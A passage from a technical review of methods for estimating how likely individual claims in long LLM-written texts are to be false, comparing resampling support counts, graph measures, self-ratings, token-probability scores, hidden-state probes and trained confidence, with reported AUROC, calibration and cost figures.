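Closeness thus rates a rare claim as more likely to be true when it appears alongside claims that many answers share. This helps only if answers with many widely shared claims are also more reliable in their other claims. In Jiang and colleagues' data, false claims tended to lie farther from other claims than true ones did. With five answers per prompt, using closeness instead of the support count raised the AUROC on biographies from 0.84 to 0.89 for GPT-3.5, from 0.81 to 0.84 for GPT-4 and from 0.80 to 0.86 for Llama-3-70B.

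Bouchard and colleagues later found much smaller gains. In their tests, the best graph measure never beat average support by more than 0.01, and closeness was not always the best graph measure. Ties may explain part of the difference. Jiang and colleagues used yes-or-no verdicts on only five answers, which left many claims with the same support count, and closeness separates those claims. Bouchard and colleagues averaged probabilities over ten answers, which produces few ties. Jiang and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since adding the model's stated confidence to the support count, partly to break ties, raised the AUROC for GPT-3.5 from 0.84 to 0.87.

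Even without closeness, the graph is useful for rebuilding an answer from the highest-confidence claims, because it includes claims from several answers and so gives a program more to choose from.

### Reducing facts to a standard form

Any method that splits several answers into claims has to decide when two differently worded claims mean the same thing. *DECK* (2026) still lists this as an open problem when answers paraphrase or reorder their content. *FactSelfCheck* (Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) tackled it by writing every fact in a standard three-part form, such as (Robert Smith, member of, The Cure).

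A language model first lists the people, things and relationships in the original text, then uses the lists to write out the facts in each sentence. When it extracts facts from the new answers, it has to choose from the same lists. This encourages the same fact to come out in the same words each time, so that a program can look for exact matches. The hallucination score is

H(f) = 1 − (number of new answers whose extracted facts include f) / N,

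which is 1 minus the support count and treats silence as evidence against the fact.

Sawczyn and colleagues compared this score with two others on 5,488 facts from the SelfCheckGPT passages. GPT-4o had labeled the facts using Wikipedia. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a method finds most of the false facts without flagging many true ones. Exact matching scored 88.0 out of 100. Asking a language model whether the extracted facts supported the claim scored 92.3, and letting the model read the full answers instead scored 93.4. Random scores reached 65.8, because about two-thirds of the facts were false.

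The standard form is convenient but loses some information. Exact matching can miss a fact that an answer expresses through a different relationship, and extraction can leave facts out. However, exact matching was the best of the three at finding false sentences on a second dataset with more varied questions, so no version was clearly best overall.

Flagging suspect facts helped correct errors more than flagging suspect sentences. Sawczyn and colleagues asked GPT-4o to correct the old GPT-3 passages from memory. Without hints, 23% of the resulting sentences were factual. A list of suspect sentences raised the share to 25%, and a list of suspect facts raised it to 31%. These figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the cut-offs for "suspect" using the same passages.

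### Splitting only where it helps

Extracting every fact takes time, much of it spent on sentences that the other answers never address. *AGSC* (Luo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses the neutral verdict to decide which sentences to split. If the other answers mostly entail or mostly contradict a sentence, the method scores it whole. If the most common verdict is neutral, the method compares the average probabilities of entailment and contradiction. A gap of more than 0.1 suggests that part of the sentence is relevant, so a language model splits it into atomic claims. Otherwise, the method treats the sentence as irrelevant and leaves it out of the score.

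Between 40% and 70% of the sentences in Luo and colleagues' tests were neutral, so with this rule AGSC took about 60% less time than splitting everything. On biographies by GPT-4.1-mini, the strength of its correlation with FActScore was 0.71, compared with 0.57 for LUQ with atomic claims. The gain was smaller on LongFact, a set of questions about 38 topics, where the figures were 0.37 and 0.33. On Llama-3-70B's answers to the same questions, AGSC did no better than LUQ-Pair.

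Leaving out neutral sentences makes sense for rating a whole answer, but it is risky for finding false statements. A sentence about an invented prize that no other answer mentions could easily get a neutral verdict with a small gap, and the method would then skip it even though an editor needs to check it.

AGSC also groups the sentences and claims by theme, so that a long answer's minor digressions don't distort its score. A unit can belong partly to several themes, with shares that add up to 1. Each theme's uncertainty is an average weighted by these shares, and each theme's weight in the final score is the sum of the same shares. Written out for n units, with γ as the share of unit h in theme k, the published formulas give

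Σₖ (Σₕ γₕₖ / n) × (Σₕ γₕₖ U(h) / Σₕ γₕₖ) = (1/n) Σₕ U(h).

The themes cancel out in the formulas, leaving a plain average. Yet Luo and colleagues report that removing the grouping by theme weakened the correlation from 0.71 to 0.68 on biographies and from 0.37 to 0.20 on LongFact. The benefit of grouping must come from something the formulas don't describe, so the evidence for weighting by theme is weaker than it looks.

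A simpler remedy is to change the prompt. Luo and colleagues found that asking for specific content, such as a person's birth and education, generally gave stronger correlations than asking for "a short bio", both for their method and for LUQ. Specific prompts make the answers more likely to cover the same facts, which leaves fewer omissions to interpret.

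## Can the model simply be asked, or its internal signals read?

Direct confidence methods avoid most of the computation that resampling requires. They use the model's answer when asked whether a claim is true, its token probabilities, or its hidden states, the long lists of numbers it computes at each token before producing the next one. The methods need different kinds of access to the model, and some also need labeled examples to learn from.

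| Method | Where the score comes from | Access needed to score a text | Labels needed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | A number the model writes when asked how confident it is | Text only | None |
| P(True) | The probability of "True" when the model judges a claim | Token probabilities | None, though labeled examples help |
| Claim-conditioned probability | The probabilities of each word and its alternatives | Probabilities of several alternatives for each word | None |
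| Semantic entropy probe | A simple classifier that reads hidden states | Hidden states | The model's disagreement with itself |
| Trained self-rating | A number the model has learned to attach to each sentence | Text only, from a model whose weights the developer can change | Truth labels from an outside source |

### Asking about a claim

In P(True), a method from Kadavath and colleagues, the prompt shows the model a question and a proposed answer, then asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. The score is the probability of "(A)" as the next token. For a long text, the prompt can show an atomic claim instead. With only two possible replies, the model can't spread its probability over many wordings of the same fact, and it has to process each claim only once.

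Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding 20 solved examples made it reasonably well calibrated, but did less to improve the ranking of right and wrong answers. Each example needs a correct verdict, so this improvement depends on a small number of reference labels.

In the same tests, models of every size were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers were their own than when they came from smaller models. One likely reason is that a model's own mistakes are answers it rated as plausible. Showing the model five of its sampled answers before asking about one of them helped with short answers, though less with computer code and worked mathematics problems. Generating those samples requires some of the extra computation that resampling does.

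In self-rating, the model instead states its confidence as a number, such as a probability from 0 to 100%. This works even when a company hides its model's token probabilities. Meyer and colleagues tested it in September 2026 on the same 99 trivia questions they had used to test agreement. When the models gave their confidence along with each answer, the AUROC was 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers then showed each model its answer again and asked for the probability that it was true, a method they call P(True) although the model writes the number itself. This gave an AUROC of 0.920 for DeepSeek and 0.959 for Sonnet. DeepSeek's ratings in this second test were too low, averaging 78% when 91% of its answers were right.

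The wording of the request affects the rating. Meyer and colleagues asked about the same answers with two more prompts. One was a paraphrase, and the other asked for the probability that the answer was wrong, which they subtracted from 1. The ratings changed by 0.04 to 0.08 on average. Between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed a cut-off of 0.8, so an editor checking everything rated below 0.8 would have had a somewhat different list with each prompt.

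Another test averaged the self-rating with the share of three new answers that matched the original, to see whether agreement between samples adds information. This raised the AUROC from 0.956 to 0.973 for DeepSeek and lowered it from 0.937 to 0.926 for Sonnet, but neither change was statistically reliable. With so few errors, the test could easily have missed a useful gain, and it used only equal weights.

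In a smaller test on claims from longer text, DeepSeek Flash wrote five claims about each of 20 people and rated its confidence in each claim. Sonnet 5 checked the claims against Wikipedia, and the researchers overruled 15 of its 20 verdicts that a claim was contradicted. After these corrections, 83 claims were supported, five were contradicted and 12 were unsettled. The average rating was 0.92 for supported claims and 0.83 for contradicted ones, with an AUROC of 0.884. The ratings were therefore of some use for deciding what to check first, but a reader who treated them as probabilities would have trusted most of the false claims. The AUROC is also a rough estimate because only five claims were false.

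### Reading the probabilities of alternative words

Token probabilities are available as soon as the model has written its answer, but they mix different kinds of uncertainty. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes uncertainty about which kind of fact to mention next, about how to word it, and about the fact itself. Its method, claim-conditioned probability, is meant to keep only the last.

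For each word in a claim, the method takes the ten most probable candidates for that position, including the word the model chose. It puts each candidate in place of the chosen word, and a natural language inference model compares the result with the original wording. A candidate that entails the original counts as the same fact in different words. A candidate that contradicts it counts as a rival version of the fact. The method discards neutral candidates, on the assumption that they would have begun a different kind of claim. The score for a word w is

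CCP(w) = E / (E + C),

where E is the total probability of the entailing candidates, including w itself, and C is the total probability of the contradicting ones.

Suppose a model has written "Ma is a flutist", and that the candidates after "Ma is a" had these invented probabilities:

| Candidate | Probability | Compared with "Ma is a flutist" |
|---|---|---|
| flutist | 0.24 | Entails |
| flautist | 0.06 | Entails |
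| cellist | 0.30 | Contradicts |
| Parisian | 0.40 | Neutral |

The score is (0.24 + 0.06) / (0.24 + 0.06 + 0.30), or 0.50. The model gave the flute and the cello equal probability, which the plain probability of 0.24 does not show.

Now suppose that "Paris" also had a probability of 0.24 after "Ma was born in", while "1955" had 0.75 and "Rome" had 0.01. The year is neutral because it answers a different question, so it is left out and the score for "Paris" is 0.24 / 0.25, or 0.96. The instrument has the same plain probability but a lower score, because the model also gave substantial probability to other instruments.

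The method scores a claim by multiplying the scores of its words, giving common function words such as "the" a score of 1. Fadeeva and colleagues report 1 minus this product as the claim's uncertainty. Using the average or lowest word score instead worked slightly less well.

The inference model's verdicts depend on how much text it is given. Results were best when it was given only the preceding words from the same claim. When it was given everything earlier in the sentence, the AUROC for one model dropped from 0.66 to 0.59, because the shared context made too many candidates look equivalent.

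Fadeeva and colleagues had several models from 2023 each write biographies of 100 famous people. They then tested the method on these biographies, using FActScore to label the English claims. The table compares the method's AUROC with those of P(True) and token entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability at the least certain word in the claim.

| Model | Claim-conditioned probability | Token entropy | P(True) |
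|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Jais 13B | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The new method scored highest for every model, although it was still far from perfect. Its lower score on GPT-3.5 may be partly due to OpenAI's interface, which returned only five candidates per position. All the methods ranked claims less accurately as the test included later sentences. Fadeeva and colleagues suggest this is because models tend to start with easy facts and move on to harder ones.

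The score is conditional on the earlier text, as it is when names are resampled in place, so one false claim can make later claims that follow from it look certain.

The method ranks claims without truth labels, so it is reference-free, but Fadeeva and colleagues used labeled claims to choose the cut-off for highlighting a claim. The method also has to match every claim to the words it came from, which failed for about 5% of claims in Vicuna's biographies.

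### Accuracy and speed in four languages

*MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for comparing methods that score claims from token probabilities. It contains 4,873 answers to factual questions in English, French, Spanish and German, written by four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The answers average about 25 tokens, much shorter than biographies.

A simple program splits the answers into 20,751 claims by starting a new claim at punctuation marks and function words. This takes 0.2% of the time needed to write the answers, whereas splitting with a language model takes at least as long as writing them. However, the program's claims are often fragments that make little sense alone.

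GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 labeled the claims using extracts from a relevant Wikipedia page, and the researchers kept only the answers where the two models agreed on every claim. That left about three-quarters of the answers and 61% of the claims. This filtering probably made the test easier, because the discarded answers were the ambiguous ones.

Claim-conditioned probability had the highest AUROC, at 0.772, but computing it took 124% as long as writing the answers. Token entropy reached 0.737 and the plain probability of the chosen tokens reached 0.732, each in 0.5% of the writing time. For a service that checks every answer as it appears, a gain of 0.035 over token entropy may not justify more than doubling the computing time.

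Fadeeva and colleagues had found that the same method added much less time, between 3% and 8% of the writing time. They left out the time to extract and match claims, but this doesn't explain the difference, since splitting the text into claims took almost no time in the newer test. The two groups used different models, hardware and versions of the method, so it's worth measuring the added time on the system where the method will be used.

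When the cut-off was set so that 80% of the flagged claims were really false, even the best method found only 23.5% of the false claims. Dentan and colleagues also found that the methods worked better in English than in the other languages, which they attribute to weaker inference models outside English. That can't be the whole explanation if token entropy, which uses no inference model, also worked better in English.

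Evidence from other languages is more limited. In Fadeeva and colleagues' tests with human labels, claim-conditioned probability had an AUROC of 0.64 in Chinese, 0.66 in Arabic and 0.68 in Russian, each with a different small model. On GPT-4's Arabic biographies its AUROC was 0.56, but that figure is very uncertain because only 15 of the 200 claims were false.

### Predicting disagreement from hidden states

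Hidden states may contain information that doesn't appear in the text. Researchers often look for it with a linear probe, which multiplies each number in a hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. Probes take little compute to train and almost none to run. Most probes designed to detect errors learn from answers that someone has labeled right or wrong, which requires a reference.

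Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained probes to predict semantic entropy instead. For each training question, they had the model write one answer at a low temperature and saved its hidden state at a chosen point. They then sampled ten more answers at temperature 1 and computed their semantic entropy. They labeled each question "high" or "low" entropy, using the threshold that made the values within each group as similar as possible. The probe learned to predict this label from the saved hidden state.

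Training therefore requires questions but not their correct answers. Once trained, the probe needs only the hidden state from a single answer. It worked nearly as well on the hidden state from the end of the question, before the model had written anything. A system could use this version to decline questions on which the model would probably give conflicting answers.

The probes predicted whether semantic entropy was high or low with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and the questions. Some of the highest values came from biomedical questions, many of which are yes-or-no questions. These tend to have low entropy, so a probe could score well just by recognizing them.

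To check that the probes were responding to the model's uncertainty, Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer to each trivia question. Its accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although its training data included no questions with passages.

Kossen and colleagues used the probes to detect wrong answers. On the kinds of questions used in training, they did about as well as probes trained on truth labels. On new kinds of questions with short answers, their AUROC was on average 0.08 to 0.11 higher than that of the label-trained probes, depending on the model. With full-sentence answers, the advantage was 0.02 for Llama-2-70B and 0.06 for Llama-3-70B. They still did not match semantic entropy computed from ten samples.

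One explanation is that a probe trained on truth labels can learn which subjects the model is good at, and this stops helping when the subjects change. Kadavath and colleagues saw a similar problem when training models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. Models trained only on trivia had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions but only 0.61 on a story-completion task. Adding that task to the training raised the 0.61 to 0.85.

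Semantic entropy probes need no reference answers, even in training, which is unusual among methods that learn from labels. But like semantic entropy itself, they can't be expected to catch errors the model makes consistently. They also require access to the model's hidden states, which companies seldom provide for commercial models. The longest answers in these tests were single sentences of about 100 characters, so the results don't show how well a probe would score separate claims within a biography.

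### Learning from truth labels

Labeled claims can also be used to correct scores after they are computed. In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026) start with the model's own rating of each claim, or with the claim's average token probability if the model is open. They can combine this score with the share of sampled answers that contain the claim. They then fit a simple curve to labeled claims to convert the scores into better-calibrated ones.

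Such a curve usually leaves the order of the claims unchanged, so it can't make errors easier to find. On GPT-4o's answers to trivia questions, the method's expected calibration error was only 0.006, but its AUROC was 0.623. A method can be well calibrated and still barely separate true claims from false ones. For example, if 80% of claims are true, a method that gives every claim 0.8 has no calibration error and an AUROC of 0.5.

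Training the model can improve the ranking too. In *LOVEC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) taught two open models, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, to write a confidence rating from 0 to 10 after every sentence. Each rating covers a whole sentence, so it can't show which part is wrong. The method, LoVeC, can also rate the sentences of a finished text without changing them.

The training uses reinforcement learning. In one version, the model writes several rated answers to each prompt, and a checker grades the accuracy of every sentence. With the grade f and the confidence c both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the main part of the reward is, apart from scaling,

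f log c + (1 − f) log(1 − c).

For a completely false sentence, f is 0. The reward is then −0.69 at a confidence of 0.5 and −2.30 at 0.9, so confident errors are penalized more heavily. The formula also discourages overstated confidence. If 70% of sentences of a certain kind are true and the rest are false, the average reward is highest when the model gives each one a confidence of 0.7. A reward based on the plain distance between f and c would be highest at 1. In the tests, the logarithmic reward led to a calibration error of 0.025, compared with 0.108 for the plain distance.

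The other version trains the model on pairs of texts that differ only in their confidence ratings. It teaches the model to prefer the text whose ratings are the checker's grades over the one whose ratings are random and wrong.

Training greatly improved Llama-3-8B's confidence ratings. On a fixed set of biographies, the rank correlation between confidence and graded accuracy was 0.11 for untrained self-ratings and 0.17 for P(True), compared with 0.65 and 0.66 for the two versions of LoVeC, which did slightly better than LUQ. Supervised training on the checker's grades reached 0.56 but left the model badly overconfident. Meyer and colleagues got better results from self-ratings, but they used newer models and trivia answers, which are easier to rate than sentences that may be partly true.

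LoVeC was about 20 times faster than LUQ on 792 prompts answered by Gemma-2-9B, because the model generates its ratings along with the text. The trained models' answers were about as long and as accurate as before, so the models had not learned to earn rewards by saying less.

Individual ratings could still mislead. In an answer about stiff person syndrome, a rare autoimmune disease, the model gave a 2 to a sentence that falsely described antibiotics as the usual treatment for an underlying infection. In another answer, about a US Supreme Court ruling on expert evidence, it gave an 8 to the false statement that the ruling assigned a panel of scientific advisors to evaluate such evidence. The ruling assigned that role to trial judges.

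LoVeC needs a reference during training, but not when it rates a text. In training, GPT-4o graded sentences using Google search results. Replacing GPT-4o with Llama-3-8B itself lowered the rank correlation on the main test set only from 0.60 to 0.58. This version needs no stronger checker, and the paper describes it as training without an outside oracle, but it still relies on the search results as a reference. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) also uses externally checked labels to train confidence in separate claims.

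The trained ratings also worked on biographies and on questions about films, cities and companies that were not in the training data. But these subjects all have good public sources. The ratings have not been tested on niche subjects, where a reference-free score is most useful.

One way to avoid the reference would be to train self-ratings on the model's agreement with itself, much as Kossen and colleagues trained their probes. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes an attempt with Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. The preregistered experiment failed, and only a later modification succeeded. The researchers argue that small models of this kind have usable information about their own uncertainty that their ratings don't reflect, since the entropy of the token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better than the ratings did.

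## How well do these scores separate true claims from false ones?

For 12 models released from 2023 to 2025, counting how many other full-length answers support a claim gave an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.84 on biographies. On other subjects, the range was 0.67 to 0.83. Question resampling did well in an early test but much worse in a later one. Results for models' ratings of their own claims vary more, though these results improved with model size in one set of tests.

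Even with the better scores, an editor would waste a lot of effort checking true claims. A method with an AUROC of about 0.78 might flag 60% of the false claims and 20% of the true ones. If 28 of 100 claims are false, the editor would check 31 flagged claims and find 17 false ones, while the other 11 false claims would go unflagged.

### Question resampling on biographies by GPT-4

Farquhar and colleagues tested question resampling on 21 short biographies by a 2023 version of GPT-4. They chose people who have a Wikipedia page but little other detailed coverage. They checked the 150 claims by hand and found that 45 were false.

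The study compared semantic entropy with two methods that ask GPT-4 directly whether a claim is true. In the simpler one, GPT-4 received the text so far and a claim, then answered "yes" or "no" to whether the claim was likely to be true. The other was a version of P(True) that also used resampling. GPT-4 received a question about the claim, the resampled answers and the original answer, and was asked ten times whether the original answer was true. The score was the share of "yes" replies.

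Semantic entropy had a substantially higher AUROC than either. Farquhar and colleagues also rejected the most doubtful claims and measured the accuracy of the rest. Semantic entropy gave the best accuracy until they had rejected 20% of the claims, after which P(True) was slightly ahead. Even a perfect method, rejecting 20% of the claims, would have removed only 30 of the 45 false ones, raising the share of true claims from 70% to 88%.

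The sample has only 45 false claims, so an AUROC of 0.8 would have a margin of error of about ±0.08. The real margin is probably wider because claims from the same biography are not independent.

The same researchers found stronger evidence for semantic entropy in tests on separate questions, whose sentence-length answers did not need to be split into claims. They used six open models and five sets of questions. The average AUROC was 0.790 for semantic entropy, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning. A classifier trained on hidden states and truth labels reached 0.687. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so Farquhar and colleagues suggested that it might become more competitive in very capable models.

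### Support counts and self-ratings in seven open models

In *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) compared support counts with direct confidence on a larger scale. They tested seven now-superseded open models from the Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 families. The prompts came from 500 biography subjects, the LongFact questions, and WildHallucinations, a list of subjects that users had raised in real conversations with chatbots. GPT-4o split the answers into claims and checked them against Wikipedia and Google search results.

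Each support count used 20 new answers and counted an answer that didn't mention the claim as evidence against it. For the smallest model in each family, the AUROC was between 0.77 and 0.84. Support counts ranked claims best in eight of the nine combinations of model and collection. The exception was Llama 3 8B on WildHallucinations, where P(True) reached 0.835 and the support count reached 0.820.

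The prompt for that version of P(True) included the topic as well as the claim. Adding the topic raised the AUROC by up to 0.09 and never lowered it. The topic may have helped because a short claim can be ambiguous out of context.

When Zhang, Yang and colleagues left silent answers out of the support count completely, the AUROC fell by 0.17 to 0.19. It fell by at most about 0.04 when Bouchard and colleagues discarded the neutral verdict, a rule that still gives silent answers some influence.

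The table compares support counts with self-ratings from 0 to 10 for all seven models. Each cell gives the AUROC for the support count, then for the self-rating.

| Model | Biographies | LongFact | WildHallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.831 / 0.711 | 0.773 / 0.669 | 0.820 / 0.798 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.825 / 0.732 | 0.737 / 0.742 | 0.783 / 0.812 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.819 / 0.650 | 0.801 / 0.679 | 0.813 / 0.681 |
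| Mistral 8x7B | 0.798 / 0.708 | 0.763 / 0.726 | 0.778 / 0.729 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.838 / 0.642 | 0.819 / 0.626 | 0.825 / 0.704 |
| Qwen2 57B | 0.823 / 0.693 | 0.783 / 0.713 | 0.817 / 0.772 |
| Qwen2 72B | 0.834 / 0.716 | 0.766 / 0.771 | 0.777 / 0.792 |

Self-ratings improved with model size in every family, while support counts got worse on LongFact and WildHallucinations. For the two largest models, self-ratings were slightly better on both. Support counts remained clearly better on biographies. Support counts may have worsened on the other two collections because larger models make fewer of the arbitrary errors that resampling exposes, but the study did not test this.

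The support counts had calibration errors between 0.06 and 0.14. Self-ratings were sometimes better calibrated, with errors of 0.02 to 0.10 on LongFact, but they could also be far too high. Mistral 7B's ratings had an error of 0.45 on biographies, where only 40% of its claims were true. Model size made little difference to the calibration of support counts, but larger models generally gave better-calibrated self-ratings.

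### Combining the two kinds of score

Resampling and self-assessment seem to pick up partly different errors. Zhang, Yang and colleagues found that scores of the same kind correlated more strongly than scores of different kinds. Combining two forms of self-assessment did not improve calibration, but combining one of them with a support count did.

The simplest combination is a weighted average, C = αA + (1 − α)B, where A and B are the two scores and α is the weight on A. This average raised the AUROC by 0.01 to 0.05 over the support count alone for the smallest model in each family. Meyer and colleagues found no reliable gain from a similar combination, but their trivia test had very few errors.

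A plain average doesn't register disagreement. With equal weights, scores of 0 and 1 average to 0.5, and so do scores of 0.4 and 0.6. Zhang, Yang and colleagues therefore tried adjusting the weight according to the difference between the scores. Their formula simplifies to

C′ = C − γ(B − A)²,

where γ is a small constant. If γ is 0.1, the first pair now scores 0.40 and the second 0.496. Another version multiplies the average by 1 − k|B − A|, where k is also small.

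These penalties improved on the plain weighted average by at most 0.013 for Llama 3 8B and made almost no difference for the other two models, so the average is a reasonable default. But it isn't entirely reference-free, because the researchers used a separate set of labeled claims to choose the weights.

### How confidence changes through a text

Zhang, Yang and colleagues also divided the claims in each answer into five equal groups, in order of appearance. Average confidence fell as the text went on, both with P(True) and with self-ratings. They contrast this with earlier work in which confidence measured from token probabilities rose during long texts.

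Support counts, by contrast, were lowest on average in the middle of the text. The researchers think this is because models tend to open and close with general statements, such as that a person is famous, which many of the new answers repeat. The middle contains more specific facts about the person's life and career, and these vary from answer to answer.

If this explanation is right, a low support count in the middle of a biography partly reflects the choice of details. A single cut-off for the whole text would then flag too many true but rarely mentioned facts in the middle, and could accept vague opening statements.

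### Three methods compared on five models

Bouchard and colleagues compared all three main approaches on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Maverick. Newer models have replaced these too, but they are more recent than those in the tests above. Each model wrote 500 biographies and answered 400 questions about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Gemini 2.5 Flash split the responses into claims and graded each claim against Wikipedia.

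The researchers sampled ten new answers per prompt for whole-text support and the graph measures. For question resampling, they wrote one question per claim and sampled six short answers. They also asked each model to rate each claim with one of six phrases, from "No chance (0%)" to "Almost certain (100%)". The table gives the AUROC for the best variant of each method.

| Method | Gemini 2.5 Flash, biographies | All five models, biographies | All five models, science and geography |
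|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-text support | 0.79 | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 |
| Graph measures | 0.80 | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 |
| Question resampling | 0.65 | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Self-rating | 0.65 | 0.59–0.69 | 0.58–0.65 |

For every model, question resampling was much worse than whole-text support at separating true claims from false ones. The early results with GPT-4 don't contradict this, since Farquhar and colleagues compared their method with direct questions to the model, not with support counts. They also used broader claims and six questions per claim, which probably helped because many atomic claims are hard to turn into good questions.

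Self-ratings beat question resampling for all five models on science and geography, but for only some of them on biographies. Self-ratings from Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the stronger models, had an AUROC of just 0.59 on biographies, so the improvement with size among the open models doesn't hold for every strong model. Self-ratings also use only six phrases, so many claims get the same score.

Every method did worse on science and geography, although about 70% of the claims were true in both sets. Results varied little between the four subjects, so one unusually difficult subject doesn't explain the drop. The researchers chose the topics with the longest Wikipedia articles, and they warn that the results may not apply to less-documented topics.

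Whole-text support had a calibration error of 0.10 to 0.15 on biographies and 0.14 to 0.17 on the other questions, close to the figures for the open models.

Choosing a cut-off is harder than one would expect from the AUROC. Bouchard and colleagues chose cut-offs for Llama 4's claims by maximizing F1, which balances the share of accepted claims that are true against the share of true claims that are accepted. On biographies, whole-text support reached an F1 of 0.84 and question resampling reached 0.81. By this measure, question resampling did no better than accepting every claim, which would also give an F1 of about 0.81 because 69% of the claims were true.

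The cut-offs seemed to transfer well between the two sets of questions when the method stayed the same, but this is weaker evidence than it appears because the best cut-offs on science and geography scored about the same as accepting every claim. When most claims are true, it makes more sense to set the cut-off by how many claims an editor can check or how many false ones are acceptable.

### From claim scores to a score for the whole answer

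In tests by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, models looked better calibrated on whole answers than on separate claims. For example, the calibration error of Llama 3 8B's support counts on biographies was 0.100 for claims but 0.056 for answers. Averaging the claim scores in an answer can hide errors that go in opposite directions. Suppose half the claims in every answer score 0.9, the other half score 0.5, and 70% of each group are true. Every claim score is off by 0.2, yet each answer's scores average 0.7, which matches its expected accuracy.

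Errors in claim scores don't cancel across an answer when they are in the same direction. When the researchers left silent answers out of the support count, Llama 3 8B was overconfident about most claims, and its calibration error was almost as high for whole answers (0.358) as for claims (0.374). Because errors in opposite directions can cancel, good calibration for whole answers is weak evidence that the individual claim scores are reliable.

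There are several ways to combine claim scores. In the earlier example, the claims about Yo-Yo Ma score 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.7, so the average is 0.55 and the minimum is 0.2. The geometric mean, which multiplies the n scores and takes the n-th root, is 0.47. It gives low scores more influence than the average does, but less than the minimum does. Another method weights each score by its rank among the claims.

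Bouchard and colleagues found that the geometric mean and the rank-weighted average each beat the simple average in only about a fifth of the combinations of model and scoring method. The scoring method mattered more than the type of average, and the best scoring method depended on the subject. The table gives the range of correlations with factual accuracy across the five models.

| Score for the whole answer | Biographies | Science and geography |
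|---|---|---|
| Average whole-text support for claims | 0.56 to 0.73 | 0.09 to 0.50 |
| Average closeness of claims | 0.57 to 0.74 | 0.14 to 0.52 |
| Average question-resampling score for claims | 0.36 to 0.61 | 0.37 to 0.61 |
| Average whole-text support for sentences | 0.25 to 0.50 | −0.06 to 0.19 |
| Similarity between full answers (BERTScore) | 0.54 to 0.67 | −0.22 to 0.21 |

The question-resampling scores in the table measure how rarely the short answers contradict one another. They were the best or within 0.01 of the best on science and geography for all five models, even though question resampling was the worst method for ranking claims there. This may be partly because asking about each claim separately removes the effect of how much the model varies its choice of facts.

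Comparing the wording of full answers, without splitting them into claims, worked fairly well on biographies but was almost useless on the other questions. Zhang, Yang and colleagues also found that scores computed from whole answers were weaker. On biographies written by the smallest models, semantic entropy for whole answers had a rank correlation with accuracy of 0.42 to 0.50, compared with 0.72 to 0.80 for average support.

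### What the methods cost

The formulas in Bouchard and colleagues give the number of extra times a language model has to generate text, beyond the original answer. For N claims, Q questions per claim and a answers per question, question resampling needs

N × (Qa + 1) + 1

generations. The extra 1 inside the brackets is the request that writes a claim's questions, and the final 1 is the request that splits the text into claims. With 25 claims, one question each and six answers per question, the total is 25 × 7 + 1, or 176.

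Whole-text support needs one generation for each new answer and one to split the original text, so ten new answers take 11 generations. The graph measures also require splitting the ten new answers and merging their claims into one list, for a total of 31 generations.

| Method | Extra generations for 25 claims | Comparisons by the inference model |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-text support, ten new answers | 11 | 250 |
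| Whole-text support, five new answers | 6 | 125 |
| Graph measures, ten new answers | 31 | about 750 |
| Question resampling, one question and six answers | 176 | 125 |

For each claim, Farquhar and colleagues' design uses two requests to write six questions, then generates three answers to each question. A text with 25 claims would need 501 generations. Their biographies contained only about seven claims each, so the actual number was closer to 144 per biography.

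Counting generations exaggerates the difference, because a short answer takes much less computation than a biography. The biographies in Bouchard and colleagues' tests averaged 80 to 96 words, so ten new ones contain roughly 900 words. If the 150 short answers averaged five words each, they would total 750 words, so the amount of new text would be similar. But question resampling sends many more requests, and each request to write a question includes the full original text.

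The graph measures take three times as long to compute as whole-text support, and their AUROC is at most 0.01 higher. For one model's answers to one set of questions, the inference model took about 2.5 hours for whole-text support and 7.5 hours for the graph measures on a single Nvidia T4, an older data-center chip. Among the methods compared here, whole-text support with five new answers offers the best trade-off between computing time and accuracy in ranking claims.

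Self-assessment can be an even faster option if a model is good at it. Zhang, Yang and colleagues report that the self-assessment methods took half an hour for 500 samples, while the methods that generated 20 new answers took 1.3 hours.

### Adding questions to a support count

Question resampling is weak alone, but it can add information to a support count. *IUQ* first measures how many of five full-length answers support a claim. The model then answers up to three questions about the claim, without seeing the original text, and estimates how often these short answers contradict the claim or anything before it. *IUQ* treats contradictions as a sign that the model invented the claim to fit what it had already written, and as a reason for more doubt about the claims that follow.

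The tests covered six models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, using 50 biography subjects and 50 subjects from LongFact. The table gives the average AUROC across the models.

| Method | Biographies | LongFact |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy of the short answers | 0.705 | 0.600 |
| Whole-text support | 0.833 | 0.723 |
| Support combined with contradictions | 0.864 | 0.740 |

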